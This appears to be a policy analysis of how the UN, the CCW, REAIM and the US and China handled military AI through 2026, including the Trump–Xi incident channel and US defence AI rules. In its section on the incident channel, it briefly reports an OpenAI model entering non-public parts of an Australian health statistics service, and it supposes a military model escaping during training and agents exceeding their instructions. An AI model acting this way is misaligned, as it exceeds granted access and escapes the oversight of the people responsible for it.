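Resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted no. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. China is on neither list, so it almost certainly voted yes, as it apparently had in 2024.

The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the text again. Its main new element was a three-day informal exchange of views in Geneva in 2026, open to every government and to companies, academics and campaigners. The UN's disarmament office would write a factual summary. The secretariat estimated that interpreters, documents, travel and technicians would cost about $78,000. The Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors wanted to proceed step by step and did "not presume a fixed endpoint".

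Governments were to discuss a report on military AI that Secretary-General António Guterres had published in June 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) summarises the views that 31 member states and 18 other contributors sent to Guterres. Many states wanted rules that covered the whole life of a system, including its design and development, but they wanted to base those rules on how armed forces apply AI, not on the technology itself. A training limit is a rule on the technology itself, so even governments that favour more regulation may not want one.

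The American delegation explained its opposition on 6 November, when the committee approved the draft. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, the delegate said that the Trump administration would "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The delegate argued that the resolution risked leading to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology and American soldiers, which would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. The delegate also rejected any reference to human rights law, and pointed out that the Pentagon had been the first military to issue a policy on autonomous weapons and to adopt ethical principles for AI. The United States welcomed talks on the subject outside the UN.

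The resolution gave the UN no control over anyone's AI. The United States worried about what might follow, and had some reason to, because Guterres had recommended a dedicated process on military AI and Bruun and colleagues describe the Geneva meeting as a possible step towards one. Still, the United States could have attended the meeting and opposed any later proposal that went too far. If Washington would not accept even a discussion for fear of where it might lead, it is very unlikely to accept a limit on AI training that the same body negotiated.

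### Forum, wording and law

Other delegations criticised the same draft for different reasons, which helps to isolate the American one.

Russia objected to almost all of the draft. Its delegate called "responsible use" a Western concept absent from humanitarian law, said that AI could reduce errors in weapon systems, and suggested holding the discussion in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost. Belarus complained that the sponsors had not defined their key terms. Iran found the word "responsible" ambiguous and thought it premature to claim that existing law fully applied to AI. Mexico voted for the draft but also complained that the sponsors alone had decided what "responsible" meant, and it wanted clearer references to human control.

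India shared the American objection to human rights law, but after abstaining on the two paragraphs concerned, it voted for the resolution as a whole. A government with this objection could therefore support the text, so the role of the UN probably decided the American vote.

The separate votes on 14 paragraphs support the same reading. Russia and Iran had both announced that they would vote against two preamble paragraphs that refer to responsible use, and each paragraph received exactly two noes. If both governments voted as announced, the United States did not vote against a term that its diplomats had promoted since 2023. Each paragraph on human rights law received one no, presumably from the United States, since Russia had announced that it would abstain. The paragraph on the format of the Geneva meeting received four noes, more than any other.

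### How far the objection to the UN extends

The United States voted against many disarmament texts that autumn, including some that had little to do with AI. In committee, it cast the only vote against a draft on environmental norms in arms control, which 170 states supported. In the full Assembly, only the United States and Israel voted against a resolution on preventing an arms race in outer space. A US vote against an AI text in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of its position on AI in particular than it would have been a year earlier.

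But on the day it opposed the AI draft, the administration joined the consensus on a permanent UN mechanism for cybersecurity, though it dissociated itself from passages on gender and development goals and insisted on low costs. Governments keep their cyber operations at least as secret as their military AI. One difference is that the cyber mechanism works by consensus, according to the Cuban delegate, so the United States can block any result it dislikes. A process created by the Assembly's majority might not give it that power.

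The United States also opposed UN action on civilian AI. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of a 40-person scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, over strong US objections, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The panel covers only non-military uses, so it posed no direct threat to the Pentagon.

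The two governments took opposite positions at the Security Council in September 2026. The Russian technology outlet CNews reported that the American representative opposed global governance of AI and any shift of responsibility to international organisations. China called for restrictions and close cooperation on safety, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused some major powers of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly. China expressed more support for limits than the United States did, but it risks little by making a general call for restrictions as long as another permanent member is certain to reject it.

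### The resolution on AI in nuclear command systems

Resolution 80/23 was the Assembly's first on AI in nuclear command systems, which governments use to detect an attack, decide on a response and send orders. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

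The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. It urges governments with nuclear weapons to publish doctrines confirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". Governments should also tell other states how they put this into practice, but only voluntarily and without prejudice to their national security. The text does not bar AI from any part of a nuclear command system.

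The United States voted against the text, whose preamble quotes the statement that Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 and urges other governments to make similar ones.

Klare attributes the US vote against the nuclear text to the administration's general hostility to international controls on AI. That hostility may have contributed, but it cannot explain why Britain and France also voted no. Both had co-sponsored the resolution on military AI that Washington opposed, so they did not object to the UN discussing the subject. Reaching Critical Will lists a joint explanation of vote by the three governments on the nuclear text, which suggests that they shared an objection to its wording on nuclear weapons.

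One possible objection to the resolution is its breadth. The Lima pledge lets software raise the alarm by itself, whereas the resolution would require people to control and oversee that software too. However, Britain and France had already committed themselves to much the same thing, which the preamble also notes. The preamble does not mention that the United States made the same commitment with them in 2022, perhaps because the second Trump administration has not clearly reaffirmed it.

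A more likely objection is that the sponsors wrote the text as a disarmament resolution. They describe the total elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, and repeat the phrase "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" four times. Britain, France and the United States oppose many resolutions of this kind. In the same session they jointly asked for votes on texts about reducing nuclear danger and banning the use of nuclear weapons, and about 50 states opposed each one. The three countries may also have objected to the verb "demands", which is much stronger than the "affirmed the need" that the White House accepted in Lima.

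Delegations also forced separate votes on two paragraphs. One put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026, and states kept it by 104 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The other expresses concern about the technical limits of AI, including biases affecting "training data and algorithmic design", and warns that faulty outputs could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. States kept it by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. This second paragraph is one of the few passages in these UN texts that address how a model acquires its abilities. It treats flawed training as a danger but includes no call for governments to restrict training, and even so slightly more than a third of participating states voted against it or abstained.

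China's vote is less clear. China did not vote against the resolution, and it explained its vote in committee, but the UN's press summary does not name the 44 states that abstained. If China voted yes, it accepted a broader principle than it had in Lima, whereas an abstention would fit the narrower wording that Xi had agreed to. Neither vote would mean that China had abandoned the pledge. The US vote against the resolution does not cancel the pledge either, since a government can reject a resolution and still follow the practice it describes.

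### The 2025 vote on autonomous weapons

The Assembly adopted its third resolution on autonomous weapons, 80/57, by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United States switched its vote from yes to no, and China abstained for the third year in a row. Bruun and colleagues attribute the American change to factors including the new administration, rising geopolitical tensions and objections to the text.

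In the resolution, states called on members of the CCW, the Geneva convention where both powers have a veto, to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". Five states voted against that paragraph, more than against any other in the text. In 2023 the United States had insisted on the central role of the CCW's expert group, so it more likely objected now to the prospect of negotiations than to where they would take place.

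China probably had a similar difficulty, because only weeks earlier its Foreign Ministry had supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Abstaining let China avoid both saying that the conditions were mature and joining Russia and the United States in opposing a treaty.

Some states near Russia moved in the opposite direction to Washington. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania and Ukraine had abstained in 2024, but none abstained or voted no in 2025, so most presumably voted yes. There is no sign here that American opposition discouraged others, in contrast to A Coruña two months later, where far fewer governments endorsed a text than at the previous summit.

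### China's white paper

China published a white paper on arms control in late November 2025, days before the Assembly voted. The paper's call for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" is broader than the Lima pledge in one respect, because it can include conventional weapons.

But the phrase may be narrower than resolution 80/23, because a network of satellites and computers that detects missiles is arguably not a weapon system. China names strategic early warning as a capability it is developing, and it could automate much of the warning process and still claim to follow its own paper. Because the white paper is a statement of national policy, Beijing decides which systems are relevant.

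### A Coruña: the first summit text without either power

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, after the organisers postponed it from September 2025. Pathways to Action, its outcome document, was the first REAIM outcome document that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 (about 41%) endorsed the document at first, and the number later rose to 40 (about 47%). In Seoul in 2024, about 61 of 96 (nearly two thirds) had endorsed the Blueprint for Action. Some allies may have hesitated because Washington stayed out, or the new text may have asked for more than they wanted to promise. According to Geopolitechs, the new text concerns the deployment of AI in warfare.

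Jin Liang of Beijing Daily, whose comments Geopolitechs translates, attributes the American decision to Washington's fear that international rules would slow its development and deployment of new technology, and so erode its lead. Jin writes for a Chinese Communist Party newspaper and has an obvious interest in blaming the United States, but his explanation resembles what the American delegate said in November 2025 about stifling innovation. Its weakness is that a non-binding document could not have slowed the Pentagon much, just as the Blueprint did not after the Biden administration endorsed it.

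Moving a discussion out of the UN is evidently not enough to win American support. The United States had claimed that the UN was the problem, and three months before the summit its delegate in New York welcomed engagement outside the UN. REAIM is outside the UN, two close American allies founded it, and its documents are not binding, yet the United States did not endorse the summit's document. Washington may have had in mind bilateral talks or talks among a few allies.

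China's decision was less surprising, since it had also declined to endorse the Seoul Blueprint and prefers the UN for this work. Jin's explanation that "responsible use" is too vague is hard to reconcile with China's apparent vote for resolution 80/58, which contains similar language and, according to the Russian delegate, also promotes the REAIM summits. China seems willing to accept these ideas in a UN resolution but, at least since 2024, not in a summit document.

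### The Geneva exchange of June 2026

The United States did not attend the meeting it had voted against, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was the first UN gathering on military AI as a whole, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026).

Experts described systems already in use, including the Maven Smart System, which helped American forces identify targets in Iran during air strikes between February and April. Many participants worried that such software speeds up decisions so much that officers have too little time to judge a target. They also warned that errors could kill civilians or escalate a conflict. Several speakers stressed that people must make any decision on nuclear weapons.

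The proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Participants did not agree on any of them, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures. Participants did largely agree that more consultations would be useful.

All of these ideas, even the ban on AI in targeting, concern how armed forces use AI. Russia had also voted against holding the meeting, but it attended and argued its case. The United States gave up the chance to do the same by staying away, which made it harder to judge which measures it might have tolerated. Klare does not report what position China took.

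### The CCW agrees to work towards an accord

The CCW's expert group had until the end of 2026 to agree on elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, used a "rolling text", a draft he revised after each round of talks. Two disputes from the 2025 sessions show how the American and Chinese positions compare.

One disagreement was over the word "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping in the description of the weapons. Most other states wanted to delete it, arguing that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it. For example, an autonomous drone that attacks unstaffed radars might escape rules on lethal weapons even though it could kill a technician standing nearby. The International Committee of the Red Cross suggested adding that a weapon is not excluded merely because it can be used without killing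 anyone. The United States initially supported this compromise, as did Israel.

The other dispute was about "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most states liked the phrase, which combines the "control" that many of them prefer with the "judgment" of Pentagon policy. Austria and Pakistan argued that existing law already requires both. The United States replied that control and judgment are useful guidance for complying with the law but not legal requirements. India and Israel asked whether people would also have to exercise this control during a weapon's design. If so, the rule would apply to development, though it would still concern the human role and not the size of a model.

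By early September 2026 more than 70 states supported using the draft elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September the talks produced an agreed text defining lethal autonomous weapons, which AFP described as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said 128 countries had agreed to it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The convention has 128 members, so the United States and China evidently both let the text through.

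The members then met in November to decide what to do with it. The chair had to cancel several formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and the last round of talks ran past 4 a.m. on 21 November. According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), the members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028. Nearly 100 countries had wanted a binding treaty quickly. The CCW decides by consensus, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, so negotiators left open whether the accord would have legal force. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement "watered-down".

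China did not block the decision, and neither report names it among the opponents of binding rules. It had reason to be satisfied, because the decision committed it to nothing for two years and the planned work matched its own approach. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, said the work would help determine which autonomous weapons states should ban and which they could permit under regulation, the same division China had proposed in 2022 between unacceptable and acceptable weapons. States will disagree over which weapons to ban, because China's version would ban only those with all five of the features it lists, while many other states want to ban any weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

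The United States accepted this mandate although it had voted against a resolution calling for much the same work. The consensus rule may explain the difference, as it may have with the cyber mechanism, because in the CCW Washington can take part for two years and still refuse the result. This suggests that the administration would be more willing to discuss a training limit where it had a veto, although a veto would also let either power block an agreement indefinitely. The rule does not explain why the United States did not endorse the A Coruña document, which no government had to accept.

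### The votes since 2023

The First Committee voted on military AI again in October and November 2026. The new resolution on autonomous weapons won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, seven more than at the same stage in 2025. The United States continued to vote against the military texts. China's votes in 2026 remain unconfirmed.

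In the table, the figures give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | Subject | First Committee | General Assembly | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241, December 2023 | Autonomous weapons | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Yes | Abstained |
| 79/62, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Abstained |
| 79/239, December 2024 | Military AI | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | Yes | Almost certainly yes |
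| 80/57, December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | No | Abstained |
| 80/58, December 2025 | Military AI | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | No | Almost certainly yes |
| 80/23, December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | No | Did not vote no; otherwise unconfirmed |
| Successors to 80/57 and 80/58, autumn 2026 | Autonomous weapons; military AI | 163 in favour on autonomous weapons | Unconfirmed | No (in committee) | Unconfirmed |

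## 2026: the Trump–Xi understandings on AI and military decisions

The Trump administration discussed military AI directly with China while US diplomats voted against UN texts on the subject. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a further understanding that AI should not take major military actions by itself, but no written statement from the talks includes it.

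### May and September: a dialogue and a channel

According to reports on the autumn summits, the Beijing meeting produced economic results. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology outlet, reports that two intergovernmental bodies, one for trade and one for investment, originated in May and the AI agreement in September.

The same economic officials handled the AI talks. When Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York before the Washington summit, the Americans proposed a dialogue in which each country would notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to War on the Rocks (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) also described the exchanges as part of economic and trade consultations. Bessent named two of the risks, Arab48 (2026) reported, and neither is a military decision: cyberattacks by non-state groups, and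 misbehaving agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves.

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. The White House (*Fact Sheet*, 2026) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry then gave separate accounts of the results.

| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
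| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |
| Name of the technology | The leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" | China "respects" the American wording |
| Human control | No counterpart in the AI provisions that War on the Rocks quotes | "AI must be kept under human control" |

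The two governments published nearly the same text on the practical results, differing mainly in their name for AI. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, and continued to use "AI".

The sentence on human control comes from Beijing's account of the presidents' conversation. War on the Rocks describes it as an echo of the Lima statement. It is much less precise, though, because the presidents named a specific decision in Lima, the use of nuclear weapons, while China named only a technology here.

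At the White House, Xi went slightly further and spoke of keeping "the development of AI" under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Like the Seoul Blueprint's call for human involvement during development, Xi's statement sets no limit on the size of a model. Before the summit, Trump had written that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China had the same position.

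### November: an agreement announced on television

The presidents met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". He counted this among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to Reuters' report of the interview, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, published in The Straits Times.

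The US-funded broadcaster VOA noted that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate more about safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence does not mention weapons, armed forces or military decisions. It is also presented as Xi's own remark, while the same account says that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relations. Chinese officials were therefore willing to record agreements from this meeting, but did not record one on military AI.

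Bessent probably did not invent the understanding he described. He leads the administration's relations with China and went on the trip. On the day of the interview, Trump told a press conference that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026) in The Epoch Times. The understanding also suits Beijing, whose disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting in Geneva in June that weapons should remain under human control. But Bessent had just returned from the summit and had an interest in its success, so he may have turned a general exchange about human control into something more specific. The White House had not answered Frudd's request for more detail when his article appeared.

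In Lima, both governments published almost the same sentence on the same day, so each could hold the other to it. After Shenzhen, China can comply fully with its own published text and still deny that it promised anything about military operations. The later understanding is broader than the Lima nuclear pledge, if Bessent reported it correctly, but the evidence that China accepted it is much weaker.

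Asked how Washington could limit military AI with China while winning the AI race against it, Bessent called these "two very different" matters and said that the United States must stay ahead. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The administration, then, sees a promise about who makes military decisions as compatible with unrestricted AI development at home.

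### Three undefined terms

Bessent worded the commitment in three ways within one interview, and each wording covers something different.

1. Humans are involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes. This could reach every decision in an army, down to the routing of supply trucks.
2. SI is not autonomous for "major military actions". This leaves out minor actions, but applies for as long as a major one lasts.
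3. "No major military operation" starts without a human. This covers only the start, so a general could order an air campaign and let software choose every target in it.

Neither government has said which operations count as major. They might judge by the number of troops, the expected deaths, the type of target or the risk of escalation, and an operation could be major by one of these measures but not another. For example, a single drone strike on a radar involves few forces, but it could risk serious escalation if the radar is part of a system that warns of nuclear attack.

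"Involved" is weaker than "in control", and would cover an officer who approves a list of targets he has no time to check. The Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would need only to approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. Bessent's words fit either reading. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in VOA's report that without defined limits on which decisions stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that China's armed forces want AI precisely so that they can decide faster than their opponents.

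The phrase "military decision" leaves unclear whose decisions count. Civilian intelligence agencies carry out cyber operations, and companies defend military networks under contract. A government could argue that neither makes military decisions.

### A cyber defence that answers within seconds

Suppose an AI system guards an American military network, and an intruder starts copying files at 100 megabytes a second. The intruder gets 200 megabytes if the system cuts off access after two seconds, but 6 gigabytes if it waits a minute for an officer to read the alert and approve the cutoff. The system therefore acts by itself, in three steps of increasing severity.

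| Response | A "military decision"? | A "major military action"? |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the infected computers | Yes | No |
| Block all traffic from the network where the attack came from | Yes | Probably not |
| Break into the foreign server behind the attack and disable it | Yes | It depends on what else the server does |

Under Bessent's first wording, a human must be involved in all three steps. If a human must approve each step, the understanding would forbid a useful defence that threatens nobody. If having an engineer write the rules beforehand is enough, a human is "involved" in everything software does, and the commitment becomes meaningless. Giving a supervisor a veto would be a compromise, but few people could use it within two seconds.

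The second wording works for the first two steps but fails on the third. Attackers often work through hijacked computers, so the server might belong to a hospital or pass on data for a Chinese missile-warning system. The software would have to identify what the server was used for before it could classify its response as major or not. In the latter case, Beijing would see an American military program disabling part of its warning network and would have no way to tell whether anyone had ordered it. Existing American policy gives little guidance on this example because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber capabilities.

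A workable rule would probably let software act alone inside a country's own network but require a person's approval for actions in someone else's. Neither government has announced such a rule.

### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had proposed something close to it in September, shortly before the Washington summit. Both took part in a US-China dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. Reuters summarised their ideas in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, published in The Straits Times.

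Sisson would allow only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. She argues that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be hacked, and that the victim might be unable to tell whether the other government had ordered the attack.

Jiang proposed explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems. He wants the two governments to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control" so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. He also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents, partly because one side could mistake the other's automatic defence for an attack and retaliate before it understands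 what happened, as in the example above.

These proposals go further than the Lima statement and Bessent's account because they name targets. Whether a nuclear command system was attacked is a question of fact, while what counts as "major" is a matter of opinion. Designers would also have to act on such a rule. If defensive software cannot reliably recognise a nuclear command server, the safe course is to prevent it from taking any action outside its own network.

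Checking compliance would still be difficult. A country that suffered a cyberattack might trace where it came from, but would struggle to determine whether a person had approved it. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, which do not include a training limit.

### How the incident channel would work

The governments have published no procedure for the channel agreed in September. Experts' suggestions and Bessent's remarks point to roughly this sequence:

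1. A company or agency discovers that one of its models has done something serious, such as breaking into a foreign network.
2. It reports this to its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in a second report by VOA, said that both countries would first need rules obliging large AI companies to do so.
3. Officials compare the incident with a threshold that the two governments have agreed.
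4. If it qualifies, they alert their counterparts and say whether the event was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.
5. The other government checks its own systems before deciding on a response. Sisson thinks that an incident touching nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

The threshold for an alert is the least settled part. Triolo sees an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country as a likely trigger. Kyle Chan, also of Brookings, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, and the company found no evidence that it had read individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are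 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If the service had been Chinese, Washington would have had to alert Beijing under Triolo's threshold, but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold could also overwhelm the staff with minor alerts.

Nobody has said who the staff would be. Triolo suggested technical specialists at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. In Beijing, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI, but He Lifeng leads the dialogue from the economic side. In Washington, several agencies share responsibility for AI. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked who would sit "at each end" and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident.

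Experience with the existing military hotline gives some reason for doubt. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that Chinese officials refused to take American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She wrote that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which can take days. An automated cyber exchange may be over in minutes. The channel could still help prevent retaliation afterwards, provided that the other government waits for the call.

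Defence programmes face a further problem, because an incident report can reveal what kind of system a developer is building. The Australian break-in, for example, happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise. A company may have to accept such disclosure, but a defence ministry whose classified model escaped during training would have to admit to its main rival that the model exists and what it can do. The ministry would have a strong incentive to stay silent, even though a runaway military system is the kind the other side could most easily mistake for an attack. Triolo himself said that the channel would last only if it protected sensitive information.

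### The November session remains unconfirmed

Both governments had announced another exchange for November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected to compare "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest topic to AI development that either side named for the talks, and China's public summary did not list it. It would also leave out most of what matters for defence programmes, because testing before release comes after training and a classified model may never be released.

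United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed a session for the 27th. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin (2026) still described it as due that month. No public account confirms that it took place, and the officials may have postponed it or talked without announcing it. It is also unclear which session was the first. United Daily News counts the September talks between He and Bessent as the first, but Wallstreetcn (2026) reported that when a journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry on 8 October when the first meeting would be, its spokesperson referred him to "the competent department".

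Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, also met in Shenzhen. The meeting produced a declaration on peace, and TASS's *Chinese diplomat hails trilateral summit as major step toward new model* mentions strategic stability but not AI. In November, Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Confidence-building without limits

War on the Rocks classifies the September results as confidence-building measures. The dialogue and the channel are not arms control, because they do not restrain AI development, shift the balance between the two countries, or provide for verification or enforcement. The Shenzhen understanding, even as Bessent describes it, also lacks verification.

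The case for such measures rests on Cold War precedents, as Kahn's defence of the Political Declaration did. American leaders used the hotline to Moscow, opened in 1963, to avoid miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 the two governments added centres for exchanging information on nuclear risks, and in 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. Barack Obama used the link in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election. A modest channel can therefore last for decades and be used for problems its founders did not foresee. It can also expose bad intentions, because a government that suddenly departs from an agreed practice gives others early warning.

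AI makes such misunderstandings more likely. In spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over a false intelligence report that AI had produced, according to War on the Rocks. A call to Beijing might have corrected the report, whereas requiring a human to decide would not have done so by itself.

Countries can abandon voluntary measures, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing data on its armed forces under a European agreement. Talks can also become an end in themselves. That is a risk here because three summits have produced a channel with no known staff and a commitment that only one side has described. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sisson was more hopeful and said even a modest agreement could be a foundation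 for later cooperation.

If she is right, the next steps would be definitions, thresholds and names of officials. A limit on training is much further off. War on the Rocks predicts that both powers will resist any constraint on development while the military value of AI remains uncertain, and Chan called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". These are forecasts, but nothing either government published after the three summits contradicts them.

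## Rules and ambitions for AI in the two countries' own defence programmes

In 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed human control of AI while their armed forces tried to adopt the technology faster. The Trump administration replaced the main US rules on AI in national security and dropped a supplier that wanted to restrict how the Pentagon used its model. China publishes its military ambitions but very few of its military rules.

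### Biden's prohibited uses and Trump's replacement

In the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), Biden (2024) ordered agencies to use AI more while protecting rights and safety. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* describes the memorandum as the fullest statement of American policy on the subject up to then.

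The restrictions were in a companion framework on AI governance and risk management. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, the framework regulated three categories of use: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affect federal personnel. DataGuidance notes that it applied to new and existing AI that agencies developed, used or bought.

Among other prohibitions, agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or to infer someone's religion from biometric data alone. They also could not remove humans from actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This was stricter than the pledge Biden made with Xi in Lima three weeks later, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. For high-impact uses, agencies had to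 assess the risks, test the system and train its operators, though their chief AI officers could waive some requirements.

None of this limited training. The framework prohibited certain purposes, and an agency that avoided them could build a model of any size.

The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework was issued as a companion to NSM-25 on the same day, so it almost certainly counts as associated guidance. The White House justified the change by saying that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and made them dependent on single suppliers.

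Trump ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both due within 90 days, by 3 September. The administration does not appear to have published the policy.

| Subject | Biden's memorandum and framework, 2024 | Trump's memorandum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | A specific list | No comparable list, but bars censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
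| Humans in nuclear decisions | Required, including for the information behind a decision | No specific provision in the public text |
| Testing of the most advanced models | Voluntary, mainly through a civilian standards institute | Methods and a test range within the national security agencies |
| Companies that restrict government use | No rule on ending their contracts | Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with waivers of up to a year |
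| Limit on the size of models | None | None in the public text |

Observers disagree about whether the memorandum loosens limits on AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more cautious approach in the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week. Michael Horowitz, who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon under Biden, found "more continuity than change" because both presidents made commanders responsible for how their forces use AI (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Council on Foreign Relations).

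EPIC's view has some merit on prohibited uses, because the public text replaces specific bans with general ones. Horowitz's description is more accurate on model training. Neither Biden nor Trump has restricted it, so the change of administration does not explain why there is no limit.

### The January 2026 strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026 for what the administration calls the Department of War. He wanted an "AI-first" force and set up seven flagship projects, including one to develop tactics for drone swarms, one to use AI agents to help manage battles and one to improve simulations.

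Hegseth instructed that the armed forces should receive the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He gave officials 180 days to add a clause allowing any lawful use to contracts for AI services. He also wrote that the danger of moving too slowly outweighs the danger of imperfect alignment, in which AI does not fully behave as its developers or users intend.

That last judgement is nearly the opposite of the reasoning behind a training limit. Supporters of such limits want developers to stop at a certain model size because they cannot be sure how a larger model will behave, whereas Hegseth acknowledged the uncertainty and decided to go ahead.

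The strategy also created a board that can waive internal requirements that no statute imposes. If a limit on model size existed only as Pentagon policy, the board could waive it for an urgent project. A law or a ratified treaty would be harder to set aside.

### The dispute with Anthropic

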